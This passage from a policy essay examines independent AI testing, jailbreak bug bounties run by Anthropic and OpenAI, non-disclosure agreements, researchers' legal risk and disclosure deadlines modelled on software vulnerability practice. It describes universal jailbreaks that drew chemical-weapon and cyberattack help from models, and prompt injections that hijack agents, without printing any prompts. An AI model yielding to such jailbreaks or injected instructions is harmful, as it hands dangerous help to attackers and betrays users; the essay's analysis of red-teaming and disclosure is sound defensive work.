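- **Pay.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a negotiated fee from the factory. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.
- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.

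Under the old system, many auditors reported false readings, and reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives led to the false reports, rather than a few dishonest people.

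Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. The drop in emissions matters for AI because the public benefits from honest reports only if they lead to safer products.

AI testing resembles the old Gujarat system in that the developer chooses the tester and often pays them. It is arguably less independent, because the developer can also insist on approving what the tester writes. But there is no comparable evidence that AI testers invent results. They are more likely to accept a narrow question, leave out an awkward finding or soften the wording, and a back-check would catch these failings less easily than a false number.

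Back-checks would also be harder to carry out on models than on chimneys. An engineer can measure the same chimney again with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit, but a second team attacking a model may get a different result because it is more skilled, and no law limits how easily a model may break. A back-check would work best on a test with fixed requests and a fixed scoring rule, provided the developer kept a copy of the exact version tested. When FAR.AI had people check its AI graders, it found that the graders had missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks, which shows how useful a second look can be.

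Randomly assigning testers to developers needs a large pool of qualified testers. Few organisations can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and fewer still can handle the results securely. If only three can do the work, each will soon be assigned to the same developer again and may hesitate to offend it. Random assignment would still stop the developer from dropping a tester for being too critical.

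In Gujarat, factories had an obvious hold over auditors because they paid them. METR takes no money from developers but still depends on them for access, and it admits that this affected its report. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund for outside assessments, like the central fund in Gujarat. The founding members of the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund. But if each developer could still refuse access to a particular tester, the larger problem of testers depending on developers for access would remain.

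The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show what a central fund would achieve alone. Gujarat had a regulator that received the reports and could punish polluters. An honest report on an AI model has less effect if nobody has the power or duty to act on it.

### The remedies on offer

Testers have begun to set their own minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard for independence, access and transparency. METR staff helped write it, so it reflects what testers want from developers, and testers have good reason to know what goes wrong. Developers have no obligation to accept it.

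The standard requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory in this movement, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that it will generally tell the public about a security vulnerability within 60 days of telling the developer. It can wait longer if both agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. The policy covers universal jailbreaks.

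For most other flaws in a model's behaviour, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible and whether publicity would help customers choose a safer product. Transluce has less reason to delay publication when a fix is unlikely, but the theory described earlier suggests that this is when the developer would want the longest delay.

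But Transluce allows binding agreements to override the 60-day limit, such as an NDA it signs when it gets special access to a model. Pre-release testers are the most likely to sign such agreements, so the policy is least dependable for their work. A version of AEF-1 that developers had also signed would be much more useful.

Outside evaluators would have better access if they worked inside the companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. METR published its findings from three weeks inside OpenAI in October, and has since published an independent assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Both projects gave outsiders better access to the evidence than an ordinary pre-release test would.

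The pledges leave the developer in control unless it also gives up the power to choose the evaluators, end their access and approve their reports. An evaluator who works in the building for months may also grow sympathetic to the developer's staff. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, but it would also remove people who had learned where to look.

After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic separately promised to give the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help with the tests, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. These promises should help the government judge the next disputed flaw, but they don't commit either side to telling the public.

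Illinois requires outside audits, so a company facing bad results could not simply skip them, as it can with voluntary testing. But Gujarat's factories were also legally required to hire auditors, and most of the false reports came from that system. The value of an audit law depends heavily on who selects the auditor, who pays and whether anyone repeats the work.

California's answer is a registry of auditors. A registry can help the public find out who does this work, and it would be a convenient starting point for assigning auditors at random or excluding those with serious conflicts of interest. But it can't by itself stop a registered auditor from trying to please a client.

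In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have when assessing the most powerful general-purpose models. The resulting requirements could matter more than a voluntary standard, because developers use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the law.

The White House accord of 29 September has the least legal force of these measures because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. According to the Associated Press, Donald Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If each company hires its own auditor and decides what to publish, the arrangement will closely resemble the one that failed in Gujarat, except that no regulator will receive the reports.

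## Bug bounties for AI models

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they find, so unlike Gujarat's auditors, they lose money if they go easy on the company. It also attracts people the developer would not have thought to hire. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But the developer still decides which flaws to pay for and whether a submission qualifies, and it often controls what the winner may say in public.

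### Prizes for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic announced the first bounty on its classifiers in August 2024. It invited 405 people and counted 183 as active participants. They had two months to find a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded.

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a demonstration version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. There was no prize at first, but on the third day the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

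Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 because it also rewarded the two participants who had finished without winning either prize.

Anthropic published unusually full results, including how many people passed each question and how often its automated grader failed. It also gave two reasons why the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but could have updated them on a live product after noticing an attack.

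Anthropic held another contest in May 2025, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), and then moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the terms of its current programme. OpenAI's first two biology bounties were the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). It followed them with the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and made the programme permanent in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

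| Bounty | Dates | Challenge | Top prize | Who can enter | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public demonstration | 3–10 February 2025 | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 for the first success | Anyone | Anthropic's disclosure policy |
| Anthropic, unreleased classifiers | Ended 18 May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass harm | $25,000 | Invited testers | Not specified at launch |
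| Anthropic, current programme | Ongoing | A set of biological questions | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Approved applicants | NDA |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 for the first success | Invited testers and approved applicants | NDA |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 for the first success | Invited testers and approved applicants | NDA |
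| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April to July 2026 | Five questions on biology | $25,000 for the first success, later raised to $50,000 | Invited testers and approved applicants | NDA |
| OpenAI, current programme | From July 2026 | A set biological challenge, starting with GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | Approved applicants | NDA |

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people entered any of its biology bounties, how long they spent or whether anyone won, so its changes to the rules are hard to interpret. It cut the number of questions from ten to five and later doubled the prize, perhaps because nobody had won and it wanted people to try harder, or because testers had succeeded and it wanted more such findings.

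Anthropic has published some results from its later testing. Cunningham and colleagues reported the one high-risk vulnerability described earlier and credited HackerOne, a bounty platform, with supporting the human testing. But Anthropic's page on its current programme gives no running total of submissions, payments or fixes.

### What the public programmes leave out

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It pays for reports of problems such as prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent and ways around account bans. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

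OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories case by case, if they offer a direct path to harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying it wants to reward bug fixes and cannot reward requests for general improvements.

A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak but can't say how to fix it therefore earns nothing from OpenAI's public programme. Its private bounty might pay, but only for biology jailbreaks and only if the company has admitted the researcher. Gleave and Barton-Cooper mention a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Under the published rules, neither programme would normally pay for one like it.

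OpenAI's reason is that safety problems in a model are not discrete bugs and often need substantial research. It asks people to report them through an unpaid form so that its researchers can use the reports to improve the model.

Paying a bounty for every jailbreak could be very expensive. Timm and colleagues found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, many of them variations on the same ideas. At $25,000 each, they would have cost xAI $11.2 million.

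But the lack of a discrete fix can't be OpenAI's whole reason, because it pays for universal jailbreaks in biology, which are no easier to fix than those in other subjects. The difficulty of judging submissions may matter as much. A contest with five set questions is fairly easy to grade, while an open offer for any jailbreak would attract trivial submissions, such as getting a chatbot to swear. OpenAI could exclude those and still pay for serious jailbreaks in cybersecurity.

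Google also excludes jailbreaks but offers up to $20,000 for other flaws in its AI products, such as agents leaking a user's private data, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

OpenAI's public programme also excludes prompt injections that succeed less than 50% of the time. A hidden instruction that hijacked 30% of the agents that read it would miss this threshold, even though an attacker who reached 1,000 agents would control about 300 of them. The forum post calls the threshold far too high. It also quotes a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI may accept a less reliable attack if its impact is high and the researcher can show it wasn't a fluke.

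The post, written while the GPT-5.5 bounty was open, reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six findings. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems were probably already robust, but also that too few people knew about the programme or OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly. It says the programme began in July 2025, eight months before the public launch, so the six findings may include some from an earlier phase.

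OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws. In November 2026, it raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) puts the new base reward for a critical flaw in a core product at up to $30,000, or $100,000 in exceptional cases. Bonuses for good reports and loyalty can take the total to $172,000.

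Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* describes one of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, slightly more than OpenAI pays for a universal biological jailbreak. Someone skilled at finding both security flaws and jailbreaks might reasonably choose to look for security flaws, especially since several people can earn money for different bugs.

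### More open programmes

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic set up a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. A researcher who finds a biological jailbreak can apply for the paid programme but has to accept its secrecy rules.

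Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure from the suspension. Anthropic could also argue that details of a biological jailbreak are more dangerous to publish, because software companies can patch the flaws hackers exploit, but people's biological vulnerabilities can't be fixed that way. That might justify withholding them, but it doesn't explain why only the biological programme pays.

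Gray Swan offers prize money through more public contests. In October 2026, the company relaunched its Arena platform with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reports that the company planned to release new challenges each week until 2 November. The contest covers prompt injection against AI agents, which OpenAI's and Google's bounties already cover, so it doesn't fill the gap for jailbreaks.

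The public Arena uses models with safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for vetted people who sign NDAs, sometimes on models without safeguards. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people have joined the Arena's online community, but probably far fewer of them could break a leading model.

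### What a researcher can expect to earn

A bounty's top prize says little about whether entering is worth the effort. A researcher who has already been admitted can estimate the return as

expected hourly return = prize × chance of finding a jailbreak × chance that the developer accepts it ÷ hours of work

Suppose a researcher plans to spend 80 hours trying to win a $25,000 prize. She has a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak that gets the model to answer every question and, if she does, a 50% chance that the developer accepts it as universal. Her expected earnings are $1,250, or about $16 an hour. Doubling the prize would raise that to about $31 an hour, and so would a guarantee that the developer would accept any such jailbreak. Clear grading rules can therefore be worth as much to a researcher as a larger prize.

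This assumes the developer pays for every accepted finding. If it pays only for the first, the return depends on how many others enter. Suppose all entrants are equally skilled and each works independently for 80 hours, which gives each a 5% chance of an accepted jailbreak.

| Entrants | Each entrant's hourly return if only the first success wins | Each entrant's hourly return if every success wins | Developer's expected cost if only the first success wins | Developer's expected cost if every success wins |
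|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.63 | $15.63 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 20 | $10.02 | $15.63 | $16,038 | $25,000 |
| 100 | $3.11 | $15.63 | $24,852 | $125,000 |

With 100 entrants, the developer gets 8,000 hours of work for about $3 an hour. But once somebody wins, the others have little reason to continue or to report a different jailbreak they have already found. On average, five of the 100 would have succeeded if everyone had kept going, and the developer may hear about only one. OpenAI can offer smaller awards at its discretion, and that possibility may persuade some people to report anyway.

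If a bounty pays for every success, entrants could submit slight variations on one jailbreak, so Anthropic pays only for new jailbreaks. Its sliding pay scale also gives researchers some reason to report partial results, although Anthropic grades these against an internal rubric and at its own discretion.

Anthropic's February 2025 contest produced similar averages. Anthropic promised $30,000, or about $8 per hour of testing, and paid $55,000, or about $15 per hour, though almost all participants earned nothing. Some people enter for enjoyment, practice or reputation, so a bounty can attract more effort than its expected payments would justify. An NDA reduces the reputational benefit by preventing winners from describing what they did.

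### Lessons from software bounties

Software companies have run bounties for much longer than AI developers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190. The bounties accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Google's security advisories and 24% of those in Mozilla's. The cost of both programmes compared favourably with that of hiring full-time security researchers.

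Mozilla paid a flat reward of $3,000, while Google's rewards averaged under $1,200 but could go much higher. Google got more than twice as many useful reports for about the same money. This suggests that people will work for a small chance of a large reward, though the two browsers may also have had different numbers of flaws to find.

In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) built a theoretical model of friendly and malicious hackers racing to find software flaws. In the model, higher bounties make friendly hackers work harder, so they are more likely to find a serious flaw first. The model also predicts that companies with bounties will release software earlier and with more potential flaws, because they expect to learn about these and fix them later.

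This last result is more worrying for AI models. A browser maker that releases a product early can repair it when a report arrives. An AI developer that relies on a bounty in the same way may learn about flaws that it can only make harder to exploit. Finding a jailbreak before attackers do is also less useful if they can adapt it to get past the defence built to stop it.

The figures on yield may not apply to AI models either. A patched browser bug usually stays fixed, and engineers can generally tell whether two reports describe the same bug. Jailbreaks are harder to tell apart, and blocking one may stop many others or almost none. A developer that paid for 500 jailbreaks might have made much less progress than Google did with 501 browser flaws.

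AI flaws are also harder to verify because the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a developer applies a 50% threshold by trying each reported attack ten times and accepting it if at least five attempts work. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass this test about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail it about 17% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors, but someone has to run and grade them, and judging answers about biological weapons takes rare expertise.

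Higher pay probably attracts more effort to AI bounties too. All four successes in Anthropic's February 2025 contest came after the company announced the cash prizes, although by then participants had also had more time to learn how the system behaved.

Higher pay can also attract poor reports. Clubic notes that curl, a widely used open-source program, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some written with AI. OpenAI's new security rewards include a 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration. The bonus works well for a software exploit, which an engineer can run and check, but less well for a jailbreak whose seriousness depends on whether the resulting instructions are correct.

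### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

People who join Anthropic's paid programme may say that it exists and that they take part. They need the company's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed, or to say which models they tested. Anthropic can publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's NDA for its GPT-5.5 bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

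Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that the confidentiality agreements in bug bounties protect developers' reputations more than the public. A participant who believes that the company wrongly rejected a serious jailbreak can't publish the evidence. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the other companies. The public and policymakers also can't tell how often participants succeed in jailbreaking a model or how long the developer takes to respond.

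Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, is just as critical. Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote her asking why a researcher would accept an NDA just to tell a company about its own flaws, possibly for no pay. Software researchers traditionally accepted a delay of a few months before publishing, and could tell other affected companies in the meantime. OpenAI's policy for ordinary security flaws is closer to that custom, since the company aims to authorise publication within 90 days of a report.

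Keeping a jailbreak secret can protect the public while it still works, so a 90-day limit suits a hard-to-fix flaw less well than an ordinary bug. The developer also has to keep the test questions secret if it wants to reuse them, because future entrants could otherwise prepare for those questions alone.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept part of this argument. They would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. These changes would address most of the public's complaints without giving attackers a working method.

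The safety argument doesn't justify withholding basic statistics. Nobody could build a jailbreak from the number of entrants, the hours they spent and the number who succeeded. Anthropic published all of these for its February 2025 contest within three days of the end, and named the winners. A developer worried about encouraging attackers could still publish the figures after a delay.

Dye's model gives a reason to be suspicious of missing results. OpenAI has announced its bounties, so readers know that it probably has some results, and "nobody won" would be good publicity. If nobody had won, and the company expected readers to take its silence as a sign that somebody had, it would have a strong reason to announce the result. But it may have a policy of not reporting results, or have had too few entrants for the outcome to mean much, so its silence is weak evidence that somebody won.

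An NDA can also make the test less reliable by deterring skilled testers. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, users of Hacker News, an online forum, complained that the program would silence participants and give them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One said the subject matched their interests but signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments don't show how many capable testers stayed away, but the loss could be serious if only a small number of people can break the model.

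### What a bounty with no winner proves

In Anthropic's February 2025 contest, nobody had made the system answer all eight questions after five days, but four people had after seven. The classifiers didn't change in those two days. If Anthropic had closed the contest on the fifth day, it could truthfully have reported that hundreds of people had attacked the system and none had got answers to all eight questions.

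The earlier contest's lack of a winner is poor evidence that its classifiers were stronger than those tested in February. One of the 339 participants in February found a clear universal jailbreak, a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, there would be a 58% probability that none of the 183 active participants in the earlier contest would succeed (0.997^183 ≈ 0.58). The calculation doesn't show that the two systems were equally strong either, because the contests had different questions and entrants.

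If OpenAI offers $50,000 for a jailbreak and nobody collects it, that suggests finding one takes more than $50,000 worth of effort only if capable people know about the prize, can join the program, trust OpenAI to pay and have no better use for their time or for the jailbreak. A criminal who already has one may make more money by using or selling it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that Anthropic has warned that researchers could turn to the black market if they lack a legitimate, well-paid way to report jailbreaks.

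A bounty's results also depend on how it defines success. To win the main prize under OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rules, a tester needed one prompt that got the model to answer all five questions without triggering moderation. A tester who got only four dangerous answers would not have won, even though an attacker might need just one of them. In that case, OpenAI could have said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by its definition.

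As with paid testing, a bounty that nobody wins is stronger evidence of security when skilled people spend a long time on the version that customers use, which requires a prize large enough to keep them working. The evidence is stronger still if the developer reports partial successes. Anthropic's chart for February shows how many people passed each of the eight questions, from 339 on the first to four on the last. The company also gives 339 as its total number of participants, so that total may leave out anyone who failed the first question.

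## Reporting a flaw without an invitation

Bounties cover only a few kinds of flaw, and most jailbreak bounties are open only to approved people. Anyone else who breaks a model's safeguards has to find somewhere to report it and hope that someone reads the report. They also take some legal risk just by testing the model.

### What happened to people who tried

Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, reported one to xAI in October 2025. xAI excludes flaws in its models from its bounty program and tells people to email a safety address instead. He writes in his article with Gleave that he sent screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

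Gleave's position at FAR.AI helps only a little. Developers dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act on FAR.AI's findings. To get findings noticed, he and Barton-Cooper have had to approach people they knew inside companies, which most researchers can't do.

They also tried the feedback tools in Google's products. A thumbs-down button lets users label an answer as unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report or let them track it. On a separate legal form, users explain why the content is unlawful in their country. Neither has a place to describe a jailbreak, so Google might learn that Gemini gave one dangerous answer without learning how to reproduce it.

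*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from consultations with 49 experts at 32 organisations about a new reporting tool. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Others had found flaws that affected several developers and asked where to send them. They often needed to report to several places, each with its own form. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

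All these people want the system to change, and some are building a replacement. Researchers whose reports led to a quick repair have less reason to write about it. An automated reply doesn't prove that xAI ignored Barton-Cooper, since the company may have acted without telling him. But FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons when it tested Grok 4.5 nine months later, so any repair was not broad enough to stop them.

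Larger surveys support only part of this testimony. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of the AI companies they reviewed, but at only 8% of model developers. The person who sent test reports to companies in February 2024 found that most handled them badly, though Google and Nvidia did well. It is fairly safe to say that reporting channels are hard to find and that some serious reports get no human answer, but nobody has measured how often such reports go unanswered.

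Invited testers can get results much faster, as CAISI did with its two ChatGPT Agent findings, though those were closer to ordinary bugs than to jailbreaks.

### The legal risk

A researcher who tests a chatbot for dangerous answers usually breaks its terms of use. The developer can close the account, which may end the research, or in principle sue for breach of contract. Longpre and Appel add that many terms ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that these bans, read broadly, could cover ordinary safety testing.

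Laws against hacking create a second risk. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A paying customer who types questions into a chatbot therefore seems unlikely to face prosecution. But the department's policy defines good-faith research as work on security flaws, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak that only produces harmful text counts as a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

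American copyright law prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on protected works, including software, but exempts good-faith security research. In 2024, the Copyright Office rejected a wider exemption for research on generative AI, concluding that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

A company can remove some of these risks by offering a safe harbour. Longpre and Appel propose that the company promise not to take legal action unless it has evidence that a researcher broke its published testing rules. About two-thirds of the companies whose policies mention AI flaws already offer some form of safe harbour. But if the policy excludes jailbreaks, as Google's does, the promise may not protect someone who tests for them.

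No company can promise researchers immunity from prosecution, or make promises for another company whose model has the same flaw. The legal risk is most serious with sexual images of children, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned researchers about this.

In its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026), HackerOne asks the British government for "robust protections" for good-faith researchers. HackerOne runs bounty programmes, so it would benefit if more people felt safe taking part. Transluce pressures developers more directly, since it may refuse to give advance warning of a flaw to any developer whose disclosure policy offers no safe harbour.

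### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's bounty for AI products covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and directs reports of content violations to other channels.

The argument that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines has some merit. In a typical disclosure programme, someone reports a bug, an engineer patches it and the company closes the case. But a jailbreak report might stay open for a year, or the company might close it without fixing anything.

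Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 partly supports Gleave and Barton-Cooper's reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The company needed only about two weeks to deal with Amazon's technique, but it had already spent more than a year building classifiers. A company that already has a filter can retrain it on a new jailbreak, but others may need to start a research project. If so, Google's objection should weaken as its defences improve.

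If a flaw will take a long time to fix, that is also a better reason for a developer to avoid promising a quick fix than to refuse reports. OpenAI agrees that jailbreaks aren't discrete bugs, yet it accepts reports of them through a form, though it doesn't pay for them. Even if Google needs years to solve the general problem, its researchers could use detailed examples in the meantime.

### How software companies hear about flaws

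Software researchers who can't get an answer from a company can ask an intermediary for help. The best-known is the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 1988. It can contact many companies at once about a shared flaw, and none of them can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

CERT/CC checks a report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it contacts the company and plans a public notice, usually for 45 days later. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says it will publish then whether or not a patch exists, though it can negotiate another date. Before publishing, it may share the information with trusted parties who can help, including rival companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The notice credits the finder unless they object, and includes the company's response even if it disputes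 the findings.

CERT/CC has used this process for jailbreaks. In April 2025, it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about flaws that affected several companies' chatbots. DeepSeek replied with a general promise to "continue to improve the model's security protection capabilities". The case shows that an intermediary can handle a jailbreak that affects several companies, but also that a company can respond without committing to a specific fix or date.

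CERT/CC also turns down some valid reports because the flaws are not severe enough or because it lacks time or staff. It could quickly run out of capacity if researchers sent it every variation on every jailbreak.

### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) measured how publishing a software flaw affects how quickly companies release a patch. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws.

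Disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch a flaw. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If a company's chance of releasing a patch were the same every day, these figures would imply an average wait of about 50 days without disclosure and 21 days with it.

Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and they responded faster when CERT/CC was involved. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC's better contacts or its analysis of the flaws may explain the faster responses. CERT/CC may also choose cases that companies would have taken seriously anyway.

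These results are observational, since nobody decided at random which flaws to publish. People may have been quicker to publicise urgent or easily fixed flaws, which would exaggerate the effect of publicity. The study also measured how fast companies released patches, not whether customers were safer overall. Publishing a flaw before a patch exists can help attackers during the weeks when everyone is exposed.

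Even if publicity motivated AI developers just as much, it would have a smaller effect on hard-to-fix flaws, and none on flaws that nobody knows how to fix. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each day of fixing an ordinary bug, which gives it a 60% chance of fixing the bug within 45 days. If immediate publication makes a fix 2.37 times as likely on any given day, the 45-day chance rises to 89%. For a jailbreak with only a 0.1% daily chance of a fix, the same increase raises the 45-day chance from 4% to 10%.

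### Deadlines for flaws with no full fix

A deadline can be useful even if the flaw will remain after it passes. Customers can stop using the model for sensitive work, and the developer can restrict a feature or block more requests while it looks for a better fix.

A deadline also weakens the developer's incentive to stay silent. In the earlier invented example, disclosure cost $1 million for each month that a flaw stayed open, and getting caught hiding it cost $10 million. Hiding a flaw that would last all year was therefore cheaper than disclosing it. But if an outsider will publish after 45 days, hiding the flaw delays exposure by only a month and a half, which saves $1.5 million but costs $10 million if the notice reveals that the developer already knew. Disclosing is then the better choice for the developer, even if it can never fix the flaw.

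However, publishing a flaw may help attackers until it is fixed. CERT/CC argues that if nobody publishes flaws responsibly, frustrated researchers will release the details themselves to force companies to act. When CERT/CC introduced the 45-day rule in 2000, it continued to withhold code showing how to exploit flaws, Government Technology reported at the time. The equivalent for a jailbreak would be a notice that names the affected models and the kind of harm but leaves out the prompts.

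Organisations that find or coordinate flaws disagree about what to do when a repair is slow or unlikely. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a software security company, normally allows more time than CERT/CC's but rules out extensions.

| Organisation | Usual time before publication | If a fix is difficult or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Allows longer for changes to standards or core parts of an operating system |
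| VulnCheck | 120 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw | May drop the timetable if the company says it won't fix the flaw |
| Transluce | At most 60 days for security vulnerabilities, unless both sides agree to more | Decides case by case for most flaws in a model's behaviour |

CERT/CC's exception seems to fit jailbreaks best, because changing how a model generalises is more like redesigning an operating system than correcting a line of code. Extra time makes sense if the developer is working on the problem. VulnCheck's rule fits a developer that has decided not to work on a fix, such as the one that told FAR.AI a fix was "not on our roadmap".

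Transluce treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently. It defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to cause real harm, and that has a specific, feasible fix. Behavioural flaws include manipulation, excessive flattery and poor responses to users' mental health problems.

Universal jailbreaks don't fit easily into this scheme. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, but if Google is right that they have no quick fix, they don't meet Transluce's own definition, and the 60-day limit might not apply. A developer could gain more time by persuading Transluce that a jailbreak can't be fixed, although Transluce doesn't have to accept the argument and can publish immediately if it thinks secrecy would do more harm.

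### Making reports easier to send

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute suggested how developers could adapt software vulnerability disclosure to jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* considers both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies want developers to define what counts as success and deal with known weaknesses before launching a programme. They also want reports to have unique identifiers and be easy to reproduce.

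The agencies also warned that sorting through reports could be expensive. In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe emphasises their advice that companies should first have mature procedures for managing security, because otherwise they may mishandle outsiders' reports. He also quotes Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, who says that "disclosure on its own is not enough" and that defences have to keep pace with attackers.

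The agencies didn't settle how open the programmes should be. Parsons (2026) explains in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* that they suggested a programme might combine the advantages of the open and invitation-only kinds by letting anyone take part while giving trusted testers extra access. Parsons, an executive at the bounty company Intigriti, argues that public programmes also train new researchers. Anthropic has an open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks and a restricted one for biology, which isn't quite the arrangement the agencies described because the two cover different dangers.

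Longpre and Appel propose a standard form that anyone could use to report a flaw to any developer. It would include the details mentioned earlier, such as how to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears, along with the developer policies it violates and tags to help staff decide what to fix first. A developer would find it harder to dismiss a flaw reported this way as a fluke.

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built, turns this idea into an online form. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

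- **Harm so far.** Has the flaw already caused an incident?
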